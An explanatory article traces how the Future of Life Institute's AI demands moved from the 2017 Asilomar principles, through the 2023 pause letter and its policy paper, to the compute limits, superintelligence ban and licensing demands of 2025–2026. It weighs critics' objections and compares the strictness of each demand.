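# How the Future of Life Institute's demands on AI moved from shared principles to prohibition

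## The Future of Life Institute and what it has asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre (University of California, Santa Cruz), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In 2017 FLI asked AI developers to cooperate on safety. By September 2026 it was asking governments to license those developers, halt part of their research and hold their executives criminally liable for significant harm.

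The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Our mission* page states that its purpose is to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Most of its effort goes into AI, while nuclear war and autonomous weapons are older and smaller concerns. FLI presses lawmakers for regulation, makes grants, runs publicity campaigns and convenes conferences. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington.

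Elon Musk gave the first large sum, $10 million for a research programme (Galef, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, 2015). Most of it was for technical work on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015). In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, part of which FLI keeps as an endowment. According to its *Finances* page, FLI now takes no money from AI companies or governments, and Buterin has no say in its decisions. However, Tallinn, a past donor, sits on the board.

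According to FLI's *About us* page, volunteers ran the organization in its early days, with Krakovna as their coordinator. The page still gives an old figure of "20+" full-time staff, but the current list on FLI's *Our people* page has 38 names, 20 of them in policy. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on its own personnel.

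Aguirre is FLI's President and CEO, and Tegmark is Founder and Chair. The five founders still make up the whole board. Some reference works still list Tegmark as president. He held that title in May 2024, when FLI published *Our Position on AI* (2024) and Aguirre was executive director.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay on why AGI should not be built, Aguirre (2025) objects that this definition does not specify which humans or which tasks. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess engine falls well short because it can only play chess, even though it plays better than any human. A firm could put a single AGI in charge of its accounts one month and its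 lawsuits the next, with nobody checking the steps in between.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the 2025 call for a ban, uses the word for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Aguirre expects such systems to work hundreds of times faster than people, and at 300 times human speed, a year of round-the-clock work takes about 29 hours. He thinks AGI could replace individual workers, while superintelligence could replace companies or whole nations. A law against superintelligence would, on its face, still let a company build an AGI that equals human experts and goes no further, but Aguirre wants governments to prevent both.

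FLI would like companies to build tool AI instead, meaning AI that does bounded tasks under human direction, such as a program that proposes drug molecules for chemists to test. In Aguirre's account, tool AI can be extremely capable, so long as its makers avoid combining the three properties that define AGI and people can control it to a degree that matches its power. The boundary therefore depends more on design and supervision than on raw ability, which makes it harder to write into a statute than a numerical limit.

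Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, supplies such a number. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean, FLI answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. Two models trained with equal compute can still differ in ability, but the measure is attractive to a regulator because an inspector can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model will do. Aguirre proposed limits on the compute used both to train models and to run them afterward.

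The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model might design a better training method for its successor, which then finds a better one for the model after it. Each round could go faster than the one before because a more capable system is doing the research. Aguirre puts the critical threshold where AI systems are as competent at AI research as the humans who now do it. Beyond it he expects a runaway in capability, and in March 2025 he allowed that the runaway had arguably begun.

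### Five questions and five demands

Five questions give a rough measure of how strict a demand is: whom it addresses, what must stop, for how long, what would end the restriction, and what the penalty is for violating it.

It matters whether a demand is addressed to companies or governments. A company can bind only itself, and it has a reason to refuse if its rivals will carry on, while a government can bind every company in its territory. The demand may be to stop a bad practice, a class of training runs or an entire research aim. A fixed term lets a company plan its return to work, but if a ban has no fixed term, whoever wants it lifted has to make the case. If a ban ends when a technical test is passed, a developer can work towards passing it, but a developer can do little alone to meet a condition that requires agreement among scientists or the consent of the public. If a demand carries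 no penalty, compliance is in practice voluntary.

The five demands below come from texts of unequal standing. The first is from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference FLI held in California. The second is from an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which used OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 as its threshold. The 2025 compute limits are from Aguirre's essay, which carries his name rather than FLI's, although he was already its executive director. The prohibition comes from a one-sentence statement. The 2026 demands are from Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), his response on FLI's behalf to a week of speeches about AI at the United Nations.

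| Demand | Whom it addresses | What must stop | For how long | What ends it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 principles | Mainly the researchers and companies that develop AI | No line of research; developers should avoid cutting corners on safety, and self-improving AI needs strict controls | No term: standing principles | Does not apply | None |
| 2023 pause | All AI labs; governments, if the labs do not act quickly | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of the period; labs should use it to agree on safety protocols | None for breaking the pause; a separate request for liability for harm caused by AI |
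| 2025 compute limits | Governments, first singly and later by international agreement | Training and running AI above fixed compute caps; building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No fixed term | A guarantee that such systems are secure | Strict liability for developers; personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst |
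| 2025 prohibition | Nobody by name; in practice, governments | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Wide agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, together with strong public support | None stated |
| 2026 demands | Every country | Development of the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular; development or release of AI without a safety guarantee | No term stated | None stated for the halt; a licence depends on the company's guarantee that its system is controllable and safe | Liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, exclusion from the market |

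The clearest change is in whom FLI addressed. In 2017 it addressed developers. In 2023 it asked developers to act, and governments to step in if they did not. From 2025 on, it addressed governments. The length of the halt it sought also changed, from a number of months to no fixed period. In between, in a May 2024 position that the five rows leave out, FLI supported a moratorium on superintelligence of at least fifteen years.

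Penalties follow a less regular course. Aguirre had already proposed criminal penalties for executives in March 2025, in the liability rules on the Keep the Future Human website, but the call for a prohibition later that year included no penalty. That call was a one-sentence statement that needed many thousands of signatures. It had no room for a list of sanctions, and any detail would have lost it signatories, whereas a long essay with one author has neither problem. The "none stated" in the table is therefore weak evidence about what FLI wanted at the time, and shouldn't be read as FLI softening its position before hardening it again. It is safer to compare the two texts that do set out penalties. In the essay, executives faced personal liability only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and prosecution only in the most egregious of those cases. In the 2026 statement, Aguirre attached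 criminal liability to "significant harm" and mentioned no test of fault. He may have left it out to keep the demand to one line, but as worded it covers more cases.

The Future of Life Institute also asked for licensing earlier than the last row suggests. Its list of letters, *FLI Open Letters*, includes one from October 2023, written with the youth group Encode Justice, whose title calls for AI licensing. The 2026 statement was new in combining a requirement for permission before development begins, a halt to one line of research regardless of permission, and loss of the market for companies that do not comply.

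### Aims or means

FLI plainly asked for more in 2026 than in 2017. Did its aims change, or only its means?

The case for continuity is that FLI kept the same goal and adopted stronger means of pursuing it. Its mission is loose enough to cover everything in the table. Someone who wants to steer a technology away from disaster may ask for cooperation while that seems likely to work and for a ban once it does not. The early principles already set conditions on building superintelligence, including that it serve all of humanity, and singled out recursive self-improvement for strict control. The later texts did not rule superintelligence out for good. In its 2024 position, FLI anticipated a time when developers could build it with adequate guarantees and the world's consent, and Aguirre wrote in 2025 that humanity might eventually choose to create systems that are less like tools.

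A passage that FLI has never taken down counts against that. In an invitation to AI safety researchers at the foot of its current staff page, FLI still states that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to speed up the research that would let people handle it wisely. The same page lists twenty policy staff, and FLI's present programme is largely to impede that development. The passage is probably a leftover, and a neglected web page proves little about what the board thinks. But it records an earlier view that progress in AI was welcome and safety research had to keep up with it, which is hard to describe as FLI's present aim pursued by milder means.

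The default has also reversed. In 2017 developers could pursue superintelligence if they met certain conditions; in 2025 they were to stop until others agreed that the conditions had been met. Both positions permit superintelligence if the conditions are met and forbid it if they are not. But when nobody knows whether they are met, as is the case now, the 2017 position lets work continue and the 2025 position stops it. Whether that counts as a new aim depends on how seriously FLI means its conditions for lifting the ban. If FLI would welcome a superintelligence that scientists judged safe and the public wanted, the ban is a means to a future it has hoped for since the beginning, but if it would look for another reason to refuse, it now aims to keep such systems out of the world.

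## The 2017 Asilomar principles

FLI first set conditions for building superintelligence in January 2017, in the last of 23 principles that it drew up with the participants of a conference at Asilomar, California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), tens of thousands of people had supported two open letters that it produced after a conference two years earlier, one on beneficial AI and the other on autonomous weapons. At Asilomar, FLI wanted to find out whether the AI field shared a vision. The guests were AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and company leaders such as Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists both Altman and Dario Amodei, then a researcher and later the head of the AI company Anthropic.

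### Drafting under a 90% rule

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. Before the meeting, the organizers compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and threats. They merged overlapping items into a draft set of principles, surveyed the attendees about it, and revised it heavily based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft and wrote detailed comments. They added several principles, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported.

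Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told FLI's interviewer, Ariel Conn, that he signed the principles because he saw them as a "meta-analysis" of lists that Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had already published (Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*). Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended, calls most of the principles "generic platitudes" and describes a lunch session at which each table argued over the wording. The blogger's own table, moderated by a philosophy professor, agreed easily, but he heard that others nearly came to blows.

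It isn't clear how many people voted. Blue and Hogan, two critics discussed below, put attendance at over 1,000, while Gizmodo wrote of "dozens of experts" in its report on the launch. The smaller figure fits a debate over lunch much better.

Under a 90% rule, any eleven of 100 voters can block a principle. As an invented example, suppose one table had proposed that companies submit their largest systems to outside inspectors before release. Participants whose employers would face inspection would have had a reason to vote against it, and a few others might have doubted that any inspector was competent to do the job. Eleven votes against it would not have been hard to find. Under the Safety principle that FLI adopted, AI systems should be safe and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The same people would have had little reason to object to this wording, because it commits nobody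 to doing anything by any date. FLI's account of the drafting leaves out the versions that lost, so evidence that the rule favored softer wording has to come from the final text.

Only one of the 23 principles, Race Avoidance, is an explicit instruction to AI developers. The Responsibility principle also names designers and builders, but only describes them as stakeholders with a responsibility. Most of the others don't specify who should act: prosperity should be shared, systems should be safe, an arms race should be avoided. Three principles use "must", and nearly all the rest use "should". Within days of the launch, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, complained that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow, since they covered only the causes of harm and the reasons for judicial decisions. He wanted developers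 to be open about what advanced systems were for and how they worked, which companies with secrets to keep from their rivals would have found hard to accept.

The rule also guaranteed less agreement than it seems to, because FLI counted support for each principle separately. Up to a tenth of the participants could have rejected any given principle. If a different tenth had rejected each of ten principles, nobody would have supported all 23. That is an extreme case, but some signatories did have reservations about the list as a whole. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was "a little bit torn" about signing, according to FLI's *Dan Weld Interview*. He disliked the wording of many principles and thought some mattered far more than others, but voting on each principle separately could not rank them by importance.

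Aguirre defended the vagueness. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo about the principle that research should aim at beneficial intelligence. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them faster and stronger. This was a reasonable first step for a young field with no common rules, but an outsider can hardly ever show that a company has broken a principle this vague.

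### Six principles and the demands that followed

Six of the principles bear on what FLI asked for later. **Race Avoidance** reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is addressed to the teams and contains no request to slow down. It also doesn't specify which standards it means, and AI research had no formal safety standards at the time. The closest later demand is in the 2023 pause letter, where FLI asked laboratories to spend the pause agreeing on shared safety protocols, in effect the standards that the 2017 text assumed were already in place.

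The **AI Arms Race** principle reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It must be meant for governments and their armed forces, though it names neither. It covers only weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision, so it did not commit anyone to opposing a race between states to build AGI, though FLI would eventually argue against a race to AGI too. Weld objected that the principle had no "operational form". Each party to an arms race can claim that it is only improving the accuracy of its weapons and that the other should relax. FLI later supported a treaty to address that problem. In September 2026, it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and United Nations officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

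Under **Capability Caution**, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. "We" presumably means the AI community, which only has to keep an open mind. No later demand resembles this one, but the 2025 prohibition depends on it, because a ban on superintelligence makes no sense to someone who is sure that machines will never reach it. The principle is neutral about how soon they might.

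The drafters used stronger language in **Risks**, under which catastrophic and existential risks in particular "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". They did not say who should make the effort or who should judge whether it was enough. Lin objected to the word "commensurate". Expected impact is usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and he worried that this formula would fail for huge harms with tiny probabilities. He gave 0.000001% as an example, or one in 100 million. If such a catastrophe would kill the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll is 75 deaths. But if it would also prevent the lives of 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss is 100 million lives. The effort the principle requires therefore depends on whether future people count, which the text does not specify. The licensing that FLI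 demanded in 2026 avoids this calculation by requiring the company to guarantee safety before it can go ahead.

In the **Recursive Self-Improvement** principle, the participants came closest to singling out a line of research as dangerous. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Again the drafters didn't specify who would apply the measures, and they didn't define "strict". Because the principle covers only systems "designed" for this purpose, it could also miss a model that a company built to write ordinary software and then found to be good at AI research. The 2017 principle allowed the work to continue under controls, whereas in 2026 FLI wanted it halted.

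Under the last principle, **Common Good**, superintelligence "should only be developed" to serve ethical ideals that people widely share, and everyone should benefit from it, not just a single country or organization. The word "only" makes this a condition on development, which assumes that somebody may build superintelligence. Because the condition concerns the developer's purpose and who benefits, a company can simply declare that it has complied, whereas other people have to satisfy the two conditions in the 2025 prohibition. Lin called Common Good perhaps the most ambitious of the principles and doubted that anyone could say what the shared ideals were.

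### Early doubts about cooperation

Seven months after the conference, Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, published several people's opinions of the Race Avoidance principle on FLI's website. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected cooperation to be "quite difficult to police", except by people accepting the principle. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. She had already told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that the related principle on a culture of trust was "a nice ideal" that some organizations and governments would not follow. Conn herself wrote that companies can't survive if they don't compete.

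Conn's contributors disagreed about why anyone would cut corners. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, attributed it to selfishness, with a team exposing everyone to harm for a gain that goes mostly to itself. Conn also quoted Musk, who said that companies "kind of have to race" because a rival that builds AI will crush one that doesn't. An appeal to conscience could do some good if Greene was right, but it would do much less on Musk's account, since a conscientious company would be under the same pressure.

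A simple case shows how competition can lead laboratories to skip safety tests. Two laboratories are equally close to a powerful system, and each can either test it for six months or release it at once. If both test, each has an even chance of being first, and the system is safe. If only one tests, it will come second. If neither tests, the chances are still even, but the system may be dangerous. As long as each laboratory cares more about being first than about the added danger, it does better to release at once, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the tests, even though each would have preferred that both test. A promise to cooperate does not change this unless somebody can check that it is kept and punish a breach.

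Slate Star Codex reported that some of the lawyers and political scientists at the conference were working on the argument. It concluded that a race inside one country calls for regulation and a race between countries calls for cooperation. The attendees were mostly American and European, and realized that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Although the argument gave them a reason to go to governments, FLI and its guests wrote the principles for developers. Gizmodo pointed out that the principles contain no call for government oversight.

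Musk had drawn the conclusion himself. His remark about racing comes from an interview before American state governors in July 2017, and Conn's quotation stops just before he said what to do about it. Fortune (2017) quotes the next part, in which he said regulators should tell the companies "you all need to just pause and make sure this is safe". According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he would let the companies proceed once the regulators were convinced that it was safe. Conn was writing about voluntary cooperation and may have cut the quotation to fit her subject. Musk, FLI's first large donor, was proposing a compulsory pause of no fixed length almost six years before FLI asked for a voluntary one of six months.

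Two of Conn's contributors were more hopeful. John Havens of IEEE argued that companies that take safety seriously will build more trust and make better products, which would give them a reason to be careful even without an agreement. This is plausible when customers can see a product's faults, but much less so when the first company to succeed takes the whole market before anyone has found them. Lin thought cooperation would first need a common professional culture, which the AI field would struggle to develop. Lawyers and architects have required training, licences and codes of ethics, but anybody who could write code could work on AI.

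Lin thought norms could work without legal force. He told Gizmodo that the United States had not joined the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines but abided by it, for fear of the political consequences. Unlike the Asilomar principles, though, that norm had a treaty behind it. Lin also warned Conn that if norms and principles were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

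### Distraction and expert consensus

Weld agreed with Capability Caution as written, but he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, and so drew attention away from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people. He had the same complaint about the Risks principle. In his interview, he argued that the immediate danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on what it has the power to do. For example, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, couldn't hurt anyone, but a far less intelligent automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

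Directly after Weld's comment, FLI printed one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy noted that cryptographers assume the worst case by default, and proposed that AI safety researchers likewise prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. He thought no harm would follow if they turned out to be wrong. He wasn't responding to Weld, and his argument doesn't address Weld's point that such preparation uses up attention. The list itself provides a better reply, because 18 of the 23 principles, including those on privacy, shared prosperity and the use of AI in courts, come before the section on longer-term issues. Weld now looks too relaxed about timing. He placed AI systems that build other AI systems "maybe someday in the distant future", but eight years later Aguirre, who is not a neutral observer, thought that the process had arguably begun.

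*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticizes the procedure rather than the content, which Weld had criticized. FLI held its conference at Asilomar, the site of a famous meeting of biologists in 1975. Scientists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and in 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a moratorium until they understood the hazards better, which researchers observed. The next February, 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar working out safeguards under which the experiments could resume. Scientists have since often cited the meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation, partly because it spared them stricter laws.

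Blue and Hogan criticize Berg's meeting because the experts treated the matter as one of laboratory safety. Their consensus on that question limited the wider debate, over whether society wanted the technology and who would profit from it, before the public had any say. They consider FLI's version worse. Berg and his colleagues were mostly publicly funded scientists dealing with hazards they understood, whereas many of FLI's guests had money at stake in AI and were discussing dangers that nobody had yet seen. Berg warned in 2008 that such meetings come too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. Blue and Hogan also accuse FLI of using the principles to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, at the expense of addressing the harms AI already does through surveillance and discrimination.

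The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited anyone to debate the principles online, under a moderator, but only after the text was finished. Aguirre defended the process to Gizmodo, saying that FLI hoped to involve a very diverse set of people while drawing on the knowledge of those who build AI. The guest list was broader than in 1975 and included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Blue and Hogan overstate parts of their case. They write that much of the programme concerned ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. Their central complaint is still correct, because people whose companies stood to profit from AI helped write the principles, while people whom AI was already harming had almost no part in writing them.

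The biologists at the earlier Asilomar meeting had stopped work before they agreed on how to restart it, whereas the participants at FLI's meeting agreed on principles while AI work continued. FLI asked for a stop six years later.

### The principles in California's legislature

The principles came closest to official status in California. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state Assembly, introduced a resolution to endorse them, and told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to none on 30 August 2018, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The resolution expressed support but created no duties. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the vote historic in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The announcement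 also shows that people with different aims could support the principles. Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's AI policy work, hoped that new norms would "counteract dangerous race dynamics", while Kiley expected the principles to reinforce "California's competitive edge".

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, FLI still introduced itself as the creator of the principles in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a United Nations consultation. That June, a second Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a resolution that analysts for the California Assembly described as "virtually identical" to Kiley's. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the analysts praised the principles for putting people's wellbeing above corporate profits, but the principles never mention corporate profits. They also wrote that the measure did not speak specifically to an existential threat from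 AI, although the Risks principle names existential risks. FLI, which by then was asking for a pause, did not register support or opposition before the committee hearing, and neither did any other organization. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none in August. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it died in the Senate.

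## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

FLI dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It had planned to withhold the text while collecting signatures, but somebody shared it on social media early, and by 29 March the letter was in the news. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories and reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

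"Pause Giant AI Experiments" judged the industry by the Asilomar principles, one of which says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". The letter said that this was not happening, and that laboratories had instead entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. The Future of Life Institute was in effect conceding that six years of shared principles had done little to change how companies behaved.

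FLI also drafted the letter differently from the Asilomar principles. At Asilomar, slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block any principle. In 2023 FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign, according to FLI's answers to questions about it, so they could refuse to sign but couldn't weaken the text. That probably helps explain why the letter, unlike any of the 23 principles, contains a request to stop a particular activity for a stated time.

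### The request, clause by clause

FLI called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In practice, this applied to only a handful of labs, because few companies could train such a system. The request covered only the training of such systems, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 and anyone could still train a weaker model.

FLI did not explain why it chose six months. During that time, labs and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials and sets a very high standard. In a footnote, FLI cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these set a much weaker standard, requiring that AI not pose "unreasonable safety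 risk". An ordinary car meets the OECD standard because most people accept some risk of a crash, but nobody could show beyond reasonable doubt that a car will not hurt anyone.

The letter does not specify what should happen if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for lawmakers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published three weeks later, describes the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place". On that reading, the pause had no end date and would lift only when a condition was met, much like the prohibition of 2025. The letter itself supports this reading, since it says labs should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. FLI had therefore already reversed the default of 2017, but only as a general principle, and the action it requested was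 much smaller.

FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. It believed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. FLI did not say in the letter who would verify the pause or how. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training, and to limit how fast compute grows. "We agree. That point is now," FLI wrote. This held OpenAI to its own words, although slower growth in compute is a milder measure than a halt.

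FLI called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It didn't specify how long to wait, which governments should act or how long the moratorium should last. Governments probably couldn't have imposed one in 2023 without new legislation. Six months later, Aguirre said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now", meaning that political leaders lacked both the legal and the technical means to halt development.

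The letter called for researchers to concentrate during the pause on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and for developers to work with policymakers on regulation.

### Why "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to apply

A rule against training powerful systems needs a limit based on something the lab knows before training, and FLI was not consistent about what that should be. It wrote "more powerful" in the letter. In its answers to questions, it wrote "larger", which for a language model usually refers to its number of adjustable values, and then suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold of compute, without giving a figure.

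FLI could not have given an exact compute limit, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. In its April paper, FLI relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who put the total at about eight times that of the next model, Google's Minerva. If Cottier was right, a rival planning a run with six times Minerva's compute could have gone ahead, because the run would have used three quarters as much as GPT-4. If GPT-4 had used only four times Minerva's compute, the same run would have used 50% more than GPT-4, and the pause would have covered it. Only OpenAI knew the true figure, and it had no reason to help a competitor by revealing it.

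Even an exact figure would soon have gone out of date. FLI acknowledged in the April paper that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for training, so a lab could eventually build a model stronger than GPT-4 within the limit. A company could also make an existing model more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without training a larger one. Developers were already connecting ChatGPT to other online services so it could order food and book travel.

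Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar complaint at MIT in April, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

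Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the threshold also froze OpenAI in place while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. Musk attracted particular suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Buterin's gift that year was far larger. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". When people worried that other countries would catch up, FLI answered that six months was too short for that. This is plausible, but FLI had asked for *at least* six months, and the answer becomes weaker the longer a pause lasts.

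### Binding law in the follow-up paper

On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a paper with seven recommendations for lawmakers, which it offered "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". The letter had already listed policies for developers to work on with policymakers, but described each in only a few words. In the paper, FLI addressed governments directly and wrote most of the recommendations as legal duties.

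| Subject | In the letter, March 2023 | In the follow-up paper, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | A "robust auditing and certification ecosystem" | Mandatory certification by accredited outside auditors before a company releases a high-risk system |
| Compute | Oversight and tracking of large pools of it | No access to large amounts without a full risk assessment; governments monitor data centres |
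| Regulators | New and capable authorities | National agencies with power to demand impact assessments and act on the risks they find |
| Liability | Liability for harm caused by AI | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI and of AI for critical functions |
| Leaked models | Watermarking to help track leaks | Compulsory watermarks in the models themselves |
| Safety research | Robust public funding | A significant increase, with at least 25% of the resources of any national AI lab |
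| AI-generated content | Systems that help tell real from synthetic | Standards for tracing content; laws requiring chatbots to be identified as such |

The compute rule was the most far-reaching of these. A company would have to assess a model's risks and plan how to reduce them before it could obtain enough chips to train the model. Suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were, and firmware in the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs. These checks would have provided the means of verification that the letter lacked, but governments would have needed years to put them in place, too late for a pause that was supposed to start immediately. The rule also came close to requiring a licence to train, three years before FLI demanded outright that development require permission.

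Strict liability means an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a medical chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the patient's family would need to show only that the advice caused the death. FLI also wanted liability to be joint and several where the developer had authorized the use, so that the family could recover the full amount from either the developer or the clinic that offered the chatbot. FLI contrasted these rules with American policy at the time, a voluntary framework that let companies "accept" the risks they created for everyone else.

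FLI made seven recommendations in April 2023, and none was for a pause. It wanted binding rules on almost everything else, but it did not ask lawmakers to impose the moratorium that its letter had named as the fallback. In its conclusion, FLI still called a pause necessary to "hold the moving target still" while governments caught up. It also admitted that governments might not be able to carry out its recommendations within six months. The European Union's AI Act took much longer than that. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament did not pass it until March 2024.

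### Who signed, and why

The best-known signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio and Russell, who had advised on the text. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and his institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Some of the early signatures were false, including, according to PC Gamer, those of Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI blamed the early leak and began checking signatures.

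FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported over 50,000 after two months, and the difference may be names that FLI never verified. The two MIT students asked why the earliest signatories, many of whom FLI had approached personally, had agreed to sign. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and spoke with 21 signatories. They wrote the paper for a university course, it was not peer reviewed, and they acknowledged that the sample was very small and biased. It includes nobody who refused to sign and too many people from MIT. However, the interviewees approved how the students represented them, so the quotations are probably fair.

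Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most did not share the letter's fears of catastrophe and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the concentration of power.

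These people signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He also thought they had slowed down as a result, but conceded that this was impossible to know.

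The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts were worried about AI, but not that they supported a halt. None of the interviewees wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but they agreed on little else. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that did not inhibit research. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. Koppel would still have signed a letter demanding that research stop altogether, but Barto probably would not have.

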